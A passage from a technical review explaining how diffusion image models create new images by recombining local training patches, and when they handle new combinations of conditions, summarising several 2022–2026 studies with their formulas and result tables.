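wᵢ ∝ exp( −‖x[u] − √a · yᵢ[u]‖² / 2(1 − a) )

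Only the weights change, and they now depend on how closely the patch around u matches the patch at the same place in each training image. Kamb and Ganguli call a generator that uses this formula the local score (LS) machine.

In the ideal formula, all pixels share one set of weights, so the whole picture converges on a single training image. In the local formula, each pixel has its own weights, so the top left of the picture can converge on one training image while the bottom right converges on another. Nearby pixels have overlapping patches, which keeps adjacent parts compatible.

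The LS machine can place a patch only where that patch occurred in training. If every cat in the training set sits on the left, it has no cat patches for the right-hand side. Equivariance removes this restriction. An equivariant model applies the same function everywhere, so it cannot tell where a patch lies, and its best estimate averages over all the positions that the patch could have come from:

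s(u) = Σ_q w_q · (√a · q(0) − x(u)) / (1 − a)

w_q ∝ exp( −‖x[u] − √a · q‖² / 2(1 − a) )

The sum runs over every patch q in the training set, from any image and any position, and q(0) is the central pixel of q. This model is the equivariant local score (ELS) machine. It is systematic with respect to position, since it can generate in one place whatever it can generate in another, but it has no comparable rule for content. Without locality, the best equivariant model can only produce shifted copies of whole training images.

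Most real convolutional networks are not fully equivariant because they pad image borders with zeros. A patch that contains a strip of zeros must therefore lie at an edge. Kamb and Ganguli adjusted the ELS machine to account for this. It compares edge patches only with training patches at the same distance from the same edge, corner patches only with those from the same corner position, and interior patches with all interior patches.

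### Patch mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli proved that if an image produced by one of these machines and its rate of change both approach a limit as the noise goes to zero, then each pixel in the final image has exactly the same value as the centre of a training patch. Of the training patches available to the machine at that position, this is the one closest to the patch around the pixel, measured by the sum of squared differences. Kamb and Ganguli call such an image a locally consistent patch mosaic.

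In each patch of a generated image, only the central pixel has to match a training patch exactly. The rest of the patch has to be closer to that training patch than to any other, so neighbouring pixels can take their values from different training images.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The patches are 3 × 3 pixels, and the edges of the image wrap around. If black is −1 and white is +1, the formulas above reduce to

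s(u) = [ √a · tanh( √a · S / (1 − a) ) − x(u) ] / (1 − a)

For the ideal score, S is the sum of all pixel values in the image, so it is the same for every pixel and they all move towards the same colour. For the LS and ELS machines, S is the sum of the nine values in the patch around u. As the noise vanishes, the tanh term approaches +1 or −1, depending on the sign of S, so each pixel takes the majority colour of its patch.

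A final image is therefore locally consistent if every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 patch centred on it. Vertical stripes two pixels wide pass this test because the patch around a black pixel covers two black columns and one white one. Stripes one pixel wide fail because the patch covers one black column and two white ones. A large black rectangle on a white background also fails, since the patch around each corner pixel has only four black pixels out of nine, but it passes once the four corner pixels turn white.

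Two training images thus allow a huge number of new ones. In an image 32 pixels wide, vertical stripes alone give about 4.9 million permitted patterns, and the number grows exponentially with width. The condition holds exactly only in the mathematical limit. When a program takes large steps from noise to image, a few pixels violate it. Kamb and Ganguli expect trained networks to satisfy it only approximately.

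### Predicting individual images

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two convolutional architectures. Their ResNet has eight layers, and each output pixel depends on at most a 17 × 17 region of the input. Their U-Net shrinks the image and then expands it, so each output pixel can depend on the whole input. They trained these networks on four sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). In each case, they gave the same 100 samples of noise to the network and the formula and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. When the network received a class label, such as "shirt", the formula used the same label.

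The theory has one adjustable setting, the patch size. In the trained networks, the region that influences a pixel shrinks as generation proceeds. For each step, Kamb and Ganguli therefore chose the patch size that best matched the network on separate runs. The sizes start large and end at 3 × 3. The theory does not predict these sizes, so part of its accuracy comes from fitting them to the network.

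The table gives the median r² over the 100 images. r² measures how much of the variation in the network's pixel values the formula explains, and 1 is a perfect match. The last column is a baseline that uses the ideal score, so it always outputs a training image.

| Dataset | Network | ELS machine | LS machine | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
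| FashionMNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| CelebA | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

In these runs, the networks took 150 steps to generate an image and the formula took 20. When the networks also took 20 steps, most of the medians were lower, and the CIFAR-10 ResNet's fell from 0.95 to 0.90. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for the better match at 150 steps. The paper's text quotes some figures from each set of runs.

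A high r² is stronger evidence for the patch formulas on some datasets than on others. On FashionMNIST, a machine that only copies training images reaches an r² of 0.80 against the U-Net, presumably because images of the same kind of clothing look alike. The results on CIFAR-10 and CelebA are more convincing, because copying explains less than 60% of the variation, while the better of the two patch formulas explains at least 90% for each network.

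Kamb and Ganguli also tested whether changing the architecture would change the outputs as the theory predicts. They trained ResNets with circular padding, which joins opposite edges of the image and so removes the last clue to position. On MNIST, both the network and the matching ELS machine then produced textures that looked less like separate digits. Their median agreement was 0.77, lower than before but far above the baseline of 0.15. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.94.

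The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Image generators are known for drawing too many fingers or limbs, and the FashionMNIST networks produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. Given the same noise, the ELS machine produced the same malformed garments. In the last stage of generation, the fitted patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether a region becomes a trouser leg depends only on nearby pixels, not on how many legs the picture already has. A model with a general rule that trousers have two legs should not make this error.

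Position matters more for faces. In CelebA, eyes and mouths appear at nearly the same place in every picture, and the U-Net uses this. The LS machine, which uses position, predicts the U-Net's images better than the ELS machine, with a median of 0.90 against 0.85. For the ResNet, whose faces are less well formed, the ELS machine predicts better. Kamb and Ganguli attribute the difference to the networks' receptive fields. The U-Net can use the border to locate any pixel, but the ResNet's receptive fields near the centre of the image do not reach the border.

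Apart from fitting the patch sizes, Kamb and Ganguli did not look inside the networks. Their results show that convolutional networks compute nearly the same function as a machine that compares patches with a stored collection, but not that the networks themselves store patches in any recognisable form.

### Networks with attention

Most current image models also use self-attention, which breaks the locality assumption by letting each position draw on every other position. Kamb and Ganguli compared the ELS machine with a publicly available U-Net with attention that was trained on CIFAR-10. They reused the patch sizes from the CIFAR-10 ResNet, so they did not fit the theory to this network. The ELS machine had a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal-score baseline, and predicted 95% of the images better than the baseline did.

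The images fell roughly into three groups. In the first, the network's output closely resembled the mosaic and was just as incoherent. In the second, the network produced a recognisable object that looked little like the mosaic, although their pixel values were still somewhat correlated. In the third and largest group, the network produced a coherent object that strongly resembled the mosaic, often by sharpening a foreground shape and smoothing the background.

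Because r² weights all pixels equally, the drop from about 0.95 to 0.77 does not measure how much attention contributes. If a prediction is perfect except in a region covering 5% of the image, and the errors there are about as large as the image's typical contrast, r² is still 0.95. In a 32 × 32 image, that region is about 50 pixels, enough for a bird's head or a horse's extra leg. A mosaic can therefore score well by getting the background and main colours right, even if it contains no object.

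The measure can also be too strict. If the formula drew the same object two pixels further to the left, a viewer would call it the same picture, but r² might fall sharply. So 0.77 shows that the layout of colours in this network's images is close to what recombined patches would give. It doesn't show whether attention only tidies up the recombined patches or follows some rule about whole objects.

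### Patch denoisers for other architectures

At about the same time, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024) reached a similar theory in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* by starting from the networks' errors. They treat a diffusion model as a denoiser, which estimates the clean image from a noisy one. This is equivalent to estimating the score. The ideal denoiser outputs the average of all training images, weighted by wᵢ as above.

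Four networks trained on CIFAR-10, including two transformers, DiT and U-ViT, were all close to this ideal at low and high noise. All four departed from it at intermediate noise, most strongly when the standard deviation of the noise was around 3. Their errors were also similar, despite the differences in architecture and training.

Locality can explain why the errors are concentrated at intermediate noise levels, the only levels where a local calculation differs much from a global one. At very low noise, even a small patch is enough to identify the training image it came from. At very high noise, the patch and the whole image are equally uninformative, and all training images get about the same weight. In both cases the two calculations give nearly the same answer, so a network can work locally with little increase in its training loss.

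Niedoba and colleagues then measured how strongly each input pixel affected a given output pixel in one of the networks, DDPM++. Half of the total effect came from a 3 × 3 patch at a noise level of 0.03 and from a 13 × 13 patch at a noise level of 30. They also ran the network on noisy images from actual generation runs and compared its output with averages of training patches. At all noise levels below 3, these averages were closer to the network's output than the ideal denoiser's output was.

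They used these results to build a generator without a neural network, called a patch set posterior composite (PSPC). For each position, it averages the training patches from the same position, weighted by how well they match the noisy input. It then averages the overlapping patches into one image. PSPC-Square uses square patches, while PSPC-Flex uses irregular ones that follow the sensitivity measured in DDPM++. PSPC-Flex therefore takes some information from the network it is meant to explain.

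Starting from the same noise, PSPC-Flex and DDPM++ produced pictures with the same general content, such as a brown-haired person against a blue background. On a similarity scale designed to detect copied images, PSPC-Flex averaged 0.55 against the networks, compared with 0.34 for the ideal denoiser. Earlier researchers counted scores above 0.6 as copies. But the PSPC-Flex pictures were consistently worse than the network's, because small errors in the middle of the process built up into visible flaws.

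### Where does locality come from?

How far the patch theory extends depends on what causes locality. If convolution causes it, a network with attention should show little of it. If the training images cause it, almost any network trained on them should behave locally, and the theory would apply far beyond small convolutional networks.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the data are the cause. Their main evidence is that the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter, shows much the same locality as deep networks. For images with mean μ and covariance matrix C, and noise of standard deviation σ, its estimate of the clean image is

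μ + C (C + σ²I)⁻¹ (x − μ)

Each row of the matrix C (C + σ²I)⁻¹ lists how much each noisy pixel contributes to the estimate of one clean pixel. The formula contains no convolutions and has no term for distance. In ordinary photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so the largest contributions come from nearby pixels. If two distant pixels always matched in some dataset, each would contribute heavily to the estimate of the other. Lukoianov and colleagues found that specialised datasets produce drastically different patterns, which approximate the principal components of the data (the main directions in which its images vary).

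They used this to build their own patch model, in which each output pixel's neighbourhood is the set of input pixels whose contribution in the Wiener filter exceeds a threshold. They conclude that a network's architecture affects image quality, but mainly serves to capture locality patterns already present in the data. Niedoba and colleagues' finding that convolutional networks and transformers make similar errors fits this view.

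Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither explanation is sufficient. They trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generated images from the same noise. The variants differed in the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image and so enlarge the receptive field, or in one other detail:

| Variant | Generated images |
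|---|---|
| Three pooling layers (standard) | New, fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | New faces, but blurred |
| Edges that wrap around | Images that ignore position |

The data never changed, so data statistics alone cannot explain why one network copies its training images and another does not. But the case against Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory is weaker than Levine and Weiss suggest. With four pooling layers, the receptive field is so large that locality hardly restricts the network, and the theory predicts copying in that case. It also predicts that wrapped edges remove information about position. Only the blur from fewer channels is clearly outside the theory, because that network had the same receptive field as the standard one.

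A second experiment is harder to reconcile with locality as a general explanation. Levine and Weiss trained plain networks without convolutions, in which every output pixel can depend on every input pixel. A network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units copied the training images, while networks with 500 or 100 units generated new ones. Limited capacity can therefore prevent copying even when nothing makes the network local. However, Levine and Weiss mostly compared the images by eye, and they trained on only 1,000 faces, which makes copying easier than it would be with the larger training sets most models use.

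The two explanations are compatible if they answer different questions. The data determine how much a network loses by ignoring distant pixels, while the network's architecture and capacity determine whether it can go beyond the local solution and memorise whole images. The 2025 preprint *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* adds a limit that follows from the data. It divides generation into an early and a late phase, separated by a narrow transition in which local denoisers necessarily fail. It tests whether local denoising is possible using conditional mutual information, which is roughly how much distant pixels still reveal about a region once its surroundings are known. In experiments on MNIST, denoisers with small receptive fields broke down at the transition. If other datasets have such a transition, attention may matter mainly during it.

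### Comparing the patch models

The patch theories were hard to compare because each team used its own networks and measures. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) writes them all as versions of one formula. Each model combines several weighted averages of training images into an output. The models differ in three settings: how much each noisy input pixel counts in the comparison with training images, how much each average contributes to each output pixel, and which images the averages draw on. In the earlier models, the first two settings are all or nothing, so a pixel is either inside the patch or outside it.

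In PSPC-Flex, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood replaced these hard edges with graded weights tuned to match DDPM++. They also tried enlarging the set of training images. Adding mirrored copies and extra images generated by a diffusion model helped consistently across noise levels, but adding shifted copies, which imitate equivariance, did not.

They then compared the formulas with a different network, NCSN++, by starting both from the same 1,000 samples of noise. The table gives r² for CIFAR-10, human faces (FFHQ) and animal faces (AFHQ). A negative value means the formula predicts the pixels worse than a constant would.

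| Model | CIFAR-10 | FFHQ | AFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| LS machine | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| ELS machine | 0.66 | not tested | not tested |
| PSPC-Square | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| PSPC-Flex | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' model | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| PSPC-Flex, tuned, with generated images | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
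| A second network (DDPM++) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The Wiener filter's results weaken the case for patches in these larger networks. The filter stores only the mean and covariance of the training images, not fragments of them. Levine and Weiss prove that a linear denoiser generates samples from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance. Yet by r², the filter matches NCSN++ better than any of the earlier patch models on CIFAR-10 and AFHQ, and nearly as well as the best of them on FFHQ. An r² of around 0.7, or the 0.77 for the U-Net with attention, is therefore not by itself evidence of a patch mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli did not test a Wiener filter, so it is unclear how closely one would have matched the convolutional networks.

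The ranking also depends on the choice of measure. PSPC-Flex has a clearly lower mean squared error than the Wiener filter on CIFAR-10 (0.042 against 0.055), which suggests that patches capture something the covariance does not. The Wiener filter's images are also oversaturated, while the patch models' images look more like the network's.

None of the formulas matches a network's images nearly as well as a second network does. DDPM++ and NCSN++ have different architectures, but given the same noise they produce nearly the same images, which are coherent where the patch models' are not. Both networks have therefore learned some regularity beyond patches and covariances. Niedoba and colleagues note that images in all three datasets generally show a single subject, and they expect that more complex images may need further changes to the formulas.

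## Why do some image models handle new combinations of conditions while others fail?

The patch theories explain how diffusion models produce new images with no caption and at most a class label. Users normally ask for a combination, such as a certain object in a certain place, which the model receives through its conditioners. Researchers can test whether a model handles new combinations of conditions by leaving some out of training and then requesting them.

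In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on variational autoencoders, an older type of generative model that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. The models often failed on combinations of properties held out of training, even when they represented each property separately. They succeeded when the properties in those combinations controlled independent parts of the image, or when the training set lacked only a few combinations.

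Early experiments on diffusion models used very simple images. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) tested models on new combinations of a single object's attributes, such as a blue triangle after training on blue squares and red triangles. The ability appeared suddenly during training, which they explained by the way probabilities multiply. If a model gets each of three attributes right with probability p, it gets all three right with probability p³, which is 13% when p is 50% but 73% when p is 90%. In *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models to generate images of a blurred spot from its coordinates. The models handled new combinations of familiar coordinates well, but did worse on coordinate values not seen in training.

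### Conditions that control separate regions

Montero and colleagues' phrase "independent parts of the image" needs an exact definition before anyone can test it on several objects. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, supplies one. Suppose that each possible condition j, such as "an object at this location", has its own region of pixels M_j, and that these regions do not overlap. The model's distribution over images is a conditional projective composition if, for every set J of active conditions,

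p(x | c_J) = p(x_rest | no condition) · Π p(x_Mj | c_j)

where the product runs over the conditions in J, and x_rest stands for all pixels outside their regions. Each region then depends on its own condition and on nothing else in the image. This is a strong requirement. A shadow that falls from one object's region into another's already violates it.

The second definition concerns the score, which tells the model how to change each pixel. A model has a local conditional score if the score at pixel i has the form

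s(i) = ∂/∂xᵢ log p(x_Nᵢ | c_Lᵢ)

so that it depends only on a limited set Nᵢ of pixels and a limited set Lᵢ of conditions. Kamb and Ganguli's local score restricts only the pixels. Neither set has to be a neighbourhood, and "local" here just means that the score depends on few things.

Bradley proved that the two properties are equivalent if, for every pixel in M_j, the score depends only on the pixels in M_j and on condition j. The score follows from the composition because taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only one term contains pixel i, so differentiating with respect to that pixel removes the others. This works at every noise level because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and preserves the product form. Conversely, if the score at pixel i does not depend on any pixel k in other regions, then ∂² log p / ∂xᵢ∂x_k = 0 for all such pairs, so log p is a sum of separate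 functions, one for each region. Exponentiating this sum gives the product.

A model with this kind of score can handle any set of conditions if it can handle each one alone. Around location j, it performs the same calculation whether the request contains one object or nine. But the proof does not guarantee that a network will learn such a score. Many functions fit a training set with one to three objects per image, and most need not give sensible results for nine.

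Bradley shows that a local conditional score is still approximately right for images that only roughly fit the definition. The total error is at most the sum of the errors from each region, and these errors shrink as noise increases. A model could therefore use the conditions to set the layout early, while the noise is high, and handle shadows and other interactions between objects in later steps.

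### Placing more objects than in training

Bradley tested the theory on CLEVR, a synthetic dataset of simple objects on a plain surface. The main networks had the same U-Net architecture and trained on the same 1.5 million images, which contained one to three objects. They differed only in how they received the locations:

- The first network received a 16 × 16 grid that marked the location of every object.
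- The second received the same kind of grid, but with only one randomly chosen object marked.
- The third received a list of all the objects' coordinates. The list had ten slots, and each object went into a random one.

The table shows each network's limit, the largest number of objects it could place. A limit of K means that, for every requested number up to K, the network produced that number at least half the time and was more than two objects short at most 10% of the time. The last two columns are for the intervention described below.

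| Objects in training images | Grid, all marked | Grid, one marked | List | Grid, one marked, locality enforced | List, locality enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | not tested |
| 1–3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 | not tested |

When asked for seven objects, with all of them marked, the grid network trained on up to three objects drew exactly seven in 808 of 1,024 images. The limit of 2 for the network trained with one marked object overstates its ability. When Bradley marked two locations, it drew one, two and three objects in 342, 387 and 293 images. These counts are close to the equal shares in its training data, so the number of marked locations apparently had no effect on how many objects it drew. Two other entries look slightly too high. The list network trained on up to five objects drew at least six in only 40% of images, and the list network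 with enforced locality drew at least nine in 43%.

The difference between the first and third networks is more surprising, because both received the location of every object. A plausible reason is that a grid cell always refers to the same place, while a slot in the list can hold any location. The list network therefore has to use the coordinates to determine which entry matters for which pixels.

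Measurements inside the networks matched the theory. Bradley requested four objects, removed one condition at a time and recorded how the output at each location changed. At high noise, each location in the first network responded almost entirely to its own condition. In the other two networks, locations responded to several distant conditions or to none. At low noise, the conditions did not affect the output of any of the three networks, which depended on nearby pixels, as the patch theories predict. Across a wider set of networks and training stages, those with stronger conditional locality also generalized further beyond the number of objects in their training data.

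To check whether locality causes the success, Bradley built it into the second network. The modified network processes the image in overlapping patches of 40 × 40 pixels. For each patch, it receives only the part of the grid inside that patch and the patch's position in the image, and only the central 8 × 8 block of the denoised patch is kept. With the same images and the same single marked object, the limit rose from 2 to 9. When the patches were as large as the whole image, the network failed again, so the patch procedure alone does not explain the improvement. Enforced locality also let a network trained only on single objects place five, although some merged. The list network improved from 3 to 9, but often put objects in slightly wrong places.

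### Nine objects without the number nine

The network with enforced locality processes each patch, about a tenth of the image, without information about the other patches, so it cannot represent the number nine. It produces nine objects because the request specifies nine locations and the network draws at each one independently. Producing more objects than the training images contained therefore doesn't require a rule that the model applies repeatedly. To that extent, the result fits the mix-and-match account.

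However, these networks combine the pieces in a general way. Each condition controls its own region whatever the other conditions are, even for sets of locations that never occurred together in training. This is an operation defined over a structure, as the abstract-structure account requires. The CLEVR results do not show whether the network learned one drawing procedure for all regions or a separate one for each, because the training images had objects everywhere and the local network received each patch's position. An experimenter could test this by training on images with no red objects in the left half and then requesting one there.

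Bradley also suggests that a network trained on images with up to five objects may learn whole clusters of objects and combine those, which would help it with crowded scenes. The units it combines would then be larger than single objects and closer to stored fragments.

### Conditions without a fixed region

Most words in a caption do not refer to a location. "Watercolour" affects every pixel, and "red" affects whichever pixels the red object occupies. Conditions like these cannot control separate regions of the image, but they might control separate features in the network. Bradley extends the theorem to this case by applying the same definitions after an invertible transformation z = A(x) from pixels to features. This makes the network's task much harder because it must learn both the transformation and its inverse. It also needs a different transformation at each noise level, because adding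 noise to pixels is not the same as adding noise to features.

Some evidence suggests that networks can combine conditions without fixed regions. A CLEVR network that received only colours and was trained on images of up to five objects could draw up to seven, judged by a looser criterion. It produced all seven requested colours in 16 of 64 images and six of them in 42.

Bradley looked for both forms of structure in SDXL, a large text-to-image model. The test caption described a dog, a horse and a cat, from left to right. The score at each pixel depended mostly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise. But replacing single words with padding had nearly the same effect at pixels in different parts of the picture, so the word "dog" did not act mainly on the left. SDXL also rarely put all three animals in the right places.

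To test the features, Bradley used 24 captions that each named a single animal, art style, food or accessory. Bradley measured how each caption shifted the network's activations relative to an empty caption, then compared the directions of these shifts by cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. If conditions control separate features, their shifts must be perpendicular. The average similarity was 0.41 to 0.47 within a category and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories.

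This is weak evidence that SDXL composes in feature space. The theory requires a similarity of zero between conditions that control separate features, and 0.3 is well above that. Similar captions would also produce similar activations in many networks that do not compose. The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity was about 1.4 to 1.6 in the features, but already 1.42 in the output pixels. Bradley describes the SDXL experiments as only suggestive and notes that the test can rule out separate features but cannot establish them.

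Only SDXL's developers know exactly which captions it trained on, so Bradley repeated the analysis on a model trained on 50 million known images from Flickr and found similar ratios. The training captions included a description of a mural that matched "a cat eating sushi", a typical example of a request that sounds new. A keyword search found no match for "a cow jumping over a candlestick", but the model still produced some plausible pictures of it.

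### The variety of training combinations

Montero and colleagues' other condition for success was that the training set lacked only a few combinations. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, varied how many were missing. They trained small diffusion transformers on 64 × 64 images of simple shapes and gave them exact values for properties such as size, position, rotation, count, shape and colour. For each pair of properties, they trained the models on about 25%, 50% or 75% of the possible combinations and tested them on the rest. Every individual value appeared in training.

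The table gives the accuracy on held-out combinations, with the first property's figure before the second's. Each is an average over six training runs.

| Properties | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour / position | 97.4 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Colour / shape | 94.5 / 93.2 | 95.6 / 98.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Colour / count | 79.9 / 38.2 | 96.1 / 37.7 | 99.9 / 97.4 |
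| Position / size | 99.8 / 46.3 | 100 / 96.0 | 100 / 99.7 |
| Position / shape | 97.6 / 12.9 | 99.6 / 54.6 | 100 / 100 |
| Position / rotation | 64.9 / 5.6 | 95.3 / 73.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Size / shape | 26.2 / 34.4 | 50.5 / 82.5 | 72.3 / 93.7 |
| Shape / count | 13.3 / 69.6 | 13.7 / 83.7 | 10.0 / 46.4 |

Sethi and colleagues also kept the total number of images for colour and shape fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 while changing the share of combinations they included. More combinations improved accuracy, even though the model saw fewer examples of each. More examples of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. In a further experiment with up to eight shapes and sixteen colours, accuracy rose with the number of colours each shape appeared with, from near 40% with two colours to between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more.

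The network seems to treat colour and shape as separate properties only after it has seen enough pairings, much as the token networks needed several shared contexts before they treated two fragments as interchangeable. Neither account in its simplest form predicts this pattern. A model with a general rule for colouring shapes should not need six colours per shape, and a model limited to content-specific fragments should still fail on some new combinations after six.

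Shape and count are the exceptions in the table. Most of the failed images contained touching objects, which the scoring program merged into one, so the low scores partly reflect poor spacing. They do not show that the model had no representation of the requested shape or number.

Sethi and colleagues also moved one property outside its training range and tested whether the model still produced the others correctly. In a model given four properties, accuracy for position, shape and colour stayed at 100% when the size was unfamiliar. An unfamiliar position lowered accuracy for shape from 100% to 32.0% and for size to 79.5%, while colour stayed at 100%. The network thus keeps colour separate from position but produces shapes reliably only at positions within its training range, which resembles weak systematicity.

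### What "left of" requires

The requests in the experiments so far state where an object goes, but the caption "circle left of star" allows the circle to be almost anywhere, as long as the star is further to the right. If x_c and x_s are the horizontal positions of the circle and the star, the condition is x_c < x_s. No pair of separate conditions, one on x_c and one on x_s, allows exactly the same arrangements, so the distribution does not divide into one factor for the circle and one for the star.

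It could divide if the network used different features, such as the midpoint between the two objects and the gap x_s − x_c. "Left of" would then only require the gap to be positive, and the midpoint could be anywhere the image's edges allow. But the gap is a feature of the pair, and the network also has to know which object belongs on the left. Alternatively, the network could first choose two suitable locations and then draw each object independently, but the first step would have to handle the relation.

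Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, tested relations alongside easier combinations. Their dataset, MOSAIC, has three tasks with ten values for each of two properties, and so 100 combinations per task:

- Attribution: the colour of a sphere and the colour of a cube.
- Counting: one to ten spheres, all in one of ten colours.
- Spatial relations: a coloured sphere at one of ten angles from a brown sphere, which can be anywhere.

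The combinations formed a 10 × 10 table, and up to eight of its diagonals were removed from training. Each diagonal contains every value of both properties once. With eight diagonals removed, each value still occurs in training, but with only two values of the other property. The networks had about 90 million parameters and were trained on 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images.

Accuracy on held-out combinations fell in all three tasks as more diagonals were left out of training. It fell least for attribution and most sharply for spatial relations, although the networks handled the relations in their training data well. With half the combinations missing, the network confused similar colours, such as purple and blue, and its counts were usually off by one, but its errors on angles had no clear pattern. It had learned to place spheres of some colours at a given angle without learning the angle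 independently of colour.

This seems to contradict Sethi and colleagues' nearly perfect results for colour and position. The results probably differ because the two studies specify position differently. Sethi and colleagues' condition gives coordinates in the image, while the MOSAIC condition gives an angle from another object, whose position the network determines. Independent drawing fails in that situation. It may also matter that Sethi and colleagues supplied positions as numbers and generated pixels directly, whereas Jeong and colleagues supplied angles as unordered labels and generated compressed versions of the images.

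Counting depends on location in the same way. Jeong and colleagues found it the hardest task to learn from limited data, even when training included every number. They then assigned each object to a fixed sector of the image, so one object always occupied the first sector, two objects the first and second, and so on. With pictures of cars, this raised accuracy from 70.0% to 99.2% with 10,000 training images, and from 87.2% to 99.8% with 100,000. The fixed layout turns a number into a list of locations, which is what the successful CLEVR network received. Without it, the network has to coordinate the whole image to get the total right. Sethi and colleagues also gave their models only a number. After training on two to seven circles, the models averaged 52.5% on zero, one, eight and nine, with large differences between training runs.

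Jeong and colleagues found that larger datasets improved accuracy on unseen combinations, while Sethi and colleagues found no consistent benefit. But Sethi and colleagues only tripled the number of images, and their task used a single coloured shape, for which the model had already mastered familiar combinations. Jeong and colleagues increased the number tenfold, using scenes that the model did not learn well from small datasets. More images seem to help a network learn individual properties, and a greater variety of combinations then helps it learn that those properties are independent.

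Jeong and colleagues also tested whether the failures came from how the network encodes the requested conditions. They replaced the condition encoder with a frozen one that kept the properties clearly separate. This helped a U-Net only slightly and a transformer somewhat more, but accuracy in both still fell as they withheld more combinations. Separate representations were not enough, as with Montero and colleagues' autoencoders and Aizawa's Turing machine.

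### Adding scores together

In all these experiments, a single network receives the whole combination as its input. Another method only ever gives the network one condition at a time and combines the resulting scores. Let p₀ be the distribution of pictures of empty rooms, p₁ of rooms with a couch and p₂ of rooms with a painting. If the couch and the painting affect separate regions, the distribution of rooms with both is proportional to p₁p₂/p₀. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

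s = s₁ + s₂ − s₀

so a program can add the couch score to the painting score and subtract the empty-room score. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, argue that this often fails when the training data contain little or nothing that resembles the target.

The result can be wrong for two reasons. The formula holds for clean images, but if the conditions interact, it no longer holds once noise is added. The network's scores are also only estimates, and these can be poor in regions with little training data. Soiffer and colleagues separated the two errors with two-dimensional Gaussian distributions, whose exact scores they could calculate. In one test, the base distribution had a variance of 1 in both directions. The first condition raised the horizontal variance to 10, and the second raised the vertical variance to 10. Their combination should have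 a variance of 10 in both directions, so it contains many points that are far out both horizontally and vertically, and the training data had few such points. In the comparison test, the base had a variance of 10 in both directions and each condition reduced one of them to 1, so the target lay well inside the training data.

The table gives the distance between the generated and correct distributions, so lower is better. The networks learned from 10,000 samples. The last column adds Feynman–Kac correction, which here runs 256 copies of the generation process at once and repeatedly discards some and duplicates others to compensate for the error due to noise.

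| Target | Exact scores | Learned scores | Learned scores with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training data | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| Outside the training data | 0.112 | 0.395 | 2.821 |

Part of the difference between the rows comes from the second target being about three times as wide, which increases all distances. The learned scores are about twice as far off as the exact scores inside the training data and three and a half times as far off outside it. The severe failure occurs only with the correction. The two conditions act on separate directions here, so the simple sum is already right. With learned scores, the correction therefore ends up selecting copies based on the network's errors.

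The failure is consistent with Bradley's theory, even though these conditions fit the definition of conditional projective composition exactly. The theory requires the network's score to be local, and an ordinary network need not learn a local score from factorised data. In the vertical direction, the first condition and the base have the same score, so s₁ and s₀ should cancel and leave only s₂. Far from the training data, however, the network estimates both badly and in different ways, so the errors don't cancel. If the vertical score ignored the first condition, as a local conditional score must, the two estimates would be identical and would cancel however bad they were. In line with this, Soiffer and colleagues found larger errors when they trained a separate network for each condition, since nothing makes the errors of separate networks match.

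Generated pictures of rooms showed similar results, though these are reported as samples without success rates. Couches and paintings usually occupy different parts of a room, while couches and coffee tables both take up floor space. When the training mixtures contained plenty of rooms with both objects, adding scores usually produced a couch with a painting but often failed to produce a couch with a table, and the correction repaired most of those failures. When such rooms were rare, the method sometimes produced a couch with a painting but never a couch with a table, and the pictures were badly distorted.

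Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in some settings of this kind, no method applied after training can efficiently produce the right images. They limit the claim to networks whose architecture and training do not specifically encourage composition. The claim does not apply to Bradley's patch-based network, because its architecture prevents distant conditions from affecting a region.

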